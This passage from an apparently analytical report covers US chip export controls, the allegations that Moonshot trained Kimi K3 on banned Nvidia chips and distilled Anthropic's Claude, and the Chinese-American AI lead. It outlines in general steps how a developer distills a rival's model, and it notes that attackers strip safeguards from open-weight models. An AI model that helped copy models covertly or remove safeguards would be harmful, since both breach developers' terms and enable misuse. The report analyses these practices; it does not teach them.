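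A short lag also doesn't show that the controls don't matter if the developer got around them. A model trained on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips is evidence of poor enforcement, and perhaps of how valuable the chips are. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, is therefore a better example than Kimi K3, because Meituan says it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022. The model is good evidence that Chinese chips can handle a very large training run. But a parameter count measures a model's size, not its ability, and the run might have been faster or cheaper on Nvidia's chips.

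### Estimating what would have happened without controls

"The controls" have also never been one fixed policy. The table lists some of the main changes.

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | first broad restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | restrictions extend to the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules |
| January 2026 | case-by-case review replaces a presumption of refusal for some chips, including the H200 |
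| May 2026 | guidance restates that exports to foreign branches of Chinese companies need a license |
| November 2026 | companies in five more countries need licenses for advanced chips |

The January change came with strict conditions, including outside testing and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie. In its May guidance, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, applied the license requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the November rule covers Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in data centers abroad. Kimi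 K3 came out four months before the rule, so its score can't show whether the rule works.

We can roughly estimate the effect of one part of the policy. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more AI computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so three million H200s would have multiplied the total by 2.5, about a year's growth at the worldwide rate. The effect on models would probably have been smaller. The United States has about seven times China's AI compute, which is a lead of a little over two years at that rate, yet Chinese models trail by only five to eight months. If extra chips shortened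 the lag in the same proportion, three million H200s would have cut it by two to four months.

This calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. It assumes that companies could install the chips at once and that computing power is the only difference between the countries. But it suggests that a large sale of chips would have mattered without erasing the American lead.

The developers' release schedules give more direct evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) has a fuller version of the Reuters story that BFM.ru summarized. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's pace would halve, and its lag behind a steadily advancing frontier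 would grow by about six months a year.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the launch could slip into 2027. One source blamed the delay so far partly on American companies' better defenses against distillation, and said the new chip rule could delay the model further. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like a model three or four times its size. The sources for the delays are anonymous, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cutoff, so neither case measures what the controls have done so far.

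### The allegations about Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using restricted American chips and of copying American models.

Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan (2026), in *White House*, notes that the United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Many later versions of Kratsios's claim are less cautious. McGuire, for instance, said that according to the White House, Moonshot had trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. Moonshot's reported worry about losing overseas computing suggests that it uses chips abroad, but doesn't show which chips, where, or for which model.

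**Distillation.** Distilling a competitor's model works roughly like this:

1. The developer collects a large number of prompts, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for example programs that fail a test.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but American companies' terms of service forbid competitors from doing so. CFR's Michael Horowitz, writing in April about earlier accusations against Chinese developers, cited 24,000 fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, that would be about 16 billion tokens, while developers train frontier models on more than ten trillion. Distillation on this scale can therefore replace part of the later training that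 teaches a model to solve problems and use tools, but not the basic training on ordinary text. The later training is expensive to do alone because it takes expert examples and a lot of trial and error.

Kratsios said that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distillation and switched methods of access to avoid detection, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). But Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had gone into K3. McGuire says that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its language resembles Fable's. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude. However, such text is widespread online, so its presence in the training data wouldn't show that Moonshot collected it covertly or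 that it made K3 much better.

Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, replied on social media. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic remark that the company must have trained a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. Fable had actually first come out 37 days before K3, though it was unavailable for part of that time. That is very little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for much longer.

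Several AI experts argued on X that a model's output has no copyright, so using it is not theft of intellectual property. This is an objection to the word "theft", since Moonshot could have distilled Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms without stealing anything in the legal sense.

If the chip allegation is true, K3 isn't evidence that China can do without Nvidia. It would still be evidence of Moonshot's engineering skill, because American companies also train on Nvidia's chips and few of them have produced anything as good. The distillation allegation, if true, would cast more doubt on that skill, because some of K3's ability would have come from American research. Moonshot might then struggle to match the next American model without access to it. Nobody knows how much worse K3 would be without Claude's answers, and Moonshot would have to train a second version without them to find out.

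The allegations also require different policies. Tighter rules on overseas data centers would do little to stop distillation, which takes only accounts with access to the American models. CFR's Jessica Brandt proposes financial sanctions and export restrictions against companies that distill those models. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop the practice and would rather deprive those companies of the chips they need for the rest of their training.

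### Choosing a measure for a purpose

A government that worries about nuclear weapons needs a different ranking from one that worries about hackers.

| Purpose | Most useful measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons science, climate, engineering | HPCG and HPL | quality of the simulation software and data |
| Training and running AI | AI chips available to a country's developers | skill in using them |
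| Hacking and defense | cyber tests with safeguards off | how well real targets protect themselves |
| Adoption abroad | price, license terms and share of use | revenue, and use that nobody reports |

El Capitan helps maintain the American nuclear stockpile (Popa, 2026, *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*). The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its laboratories simulate how aging warheads would behave. Like climate models, these simulations need 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine could in principle do similar work, but the published research done on it covers subjects such as brain activity and magnetism, so any weapons use is conjecture.

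First place would matter little for this purpose anyway. A machine 22 percent faster finishes a ten-day simulation in a little over eight days. Data from past explosions, which scientists use to check their simulations, could matter more. The United States has carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and China 45.

Military uses of AI, such as analyzing images or planning operations, depend on low-precision computing and good models, on which the TOP500 has little to offer. Hacking needs its own tests. A government that wants to break into well-defended systems needs the best model available, and Kimi K3 produced no full exploits where the leading American models averaged 20. Criminals who attack a small company need only a model that is good enough. They can download an open-weight one and strip out its safeguards, so defenders should look at what the model can do as well as how far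 it trails. (McGuire said that the joint British and American test put K3 about six months behind in hacking, but the test gave no lag in months.)

### Cheap open models or the frontier

*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that the United States has staked its leadership on frontier models and may be losing to cheaper, open ones. Horowitz argues more fully that a country gains wealth and military power from AI by using it, and that most uses need a good-enough model that organizations can afford and adapt. Chinese models are cheap and open, which helps them spread, especially in poorer countries. Chan adds that open weights help a company with too few chips, because others can run the model for it.

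There is some evidence that this is happening. Chinese models have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face. According to a CNBC analysis cited by Notebookcheck, Chinese models also received 46.4 percent of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, while American models received 35.7 percent. The American delivery company DoorDash gives some of its simpler work to Kimi, and the programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent.

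OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and those requests don't appear in OpenRouter's count. Counting requests also doesn't measure the value of the work.

The best Chinese models also aren't always cheap. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for K3, more than some versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models. K3 is far too large for an ordinary computer, and McGuire notes that nearly all the cloud chips that can run it are American. A country that adopts K3 may therefore depend on both a Chinese developer and an American chip maker. Moonshot's license also requires a separate agreement for companies that make more than $20 million a year from selling access to models.

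The case for the frontier is strongest for tasks that weaker models can't do. A slightly better model adds little to a customer-service chatbot, but the best model may find new software flaws or design a drug where ten cheaper ones fail. McGuire also argues that American companies can't justify spending billions on new models if others copy them for free, and that if they stopped, the followers would eventually have nothing to copy.

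Companies in this debate have commercial interests in its outcome. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it, and his company sells the chips that run open models. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter in July against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign, though its chief executive said the company had never called for a ban.

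### When a lead of six months matters

A lead is worth little if competitors can copy the leader's work before the leader benefits from it. China's strategy, which Chow calls "fast following", aims to do this, and distillation speeds it up. Better defenses against distillation could therefore make the same six-month lead more valuable.

Slow adoption also reduces the value of a lead. If a hospital or an army takes two years to approve and install a new system, it will be using old models whether or not its country leads, and a country that installs second-best models quickly could benefit more from AI. A lead matters more in hacking, because a model can find flaws on the day its developer finishes it. A six-month lead may be long enough to repair the most important software before an equally capable open model appears.

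The strongest reason to care about a short lead is that AI may speed up its own development, and the country that is ahead would get the faster tools first. Suppose the frontier advances by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, and China trails by 7 points, or six months. If AI then doubles the pace of American research while Chinese research continues as before, after a year China trails by 21 points, or nine months at the new American pace.

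McGuire suggested in April that this might already be happening. Epoch AI's scores did not show it by July, when Kimi K3 narrowed the gap. Chinese developers can also use AI in their research, including American models where they can get access. If they followed the same accelerating path six months behind, the gap in points would grow even though the lag in time stayed the same.
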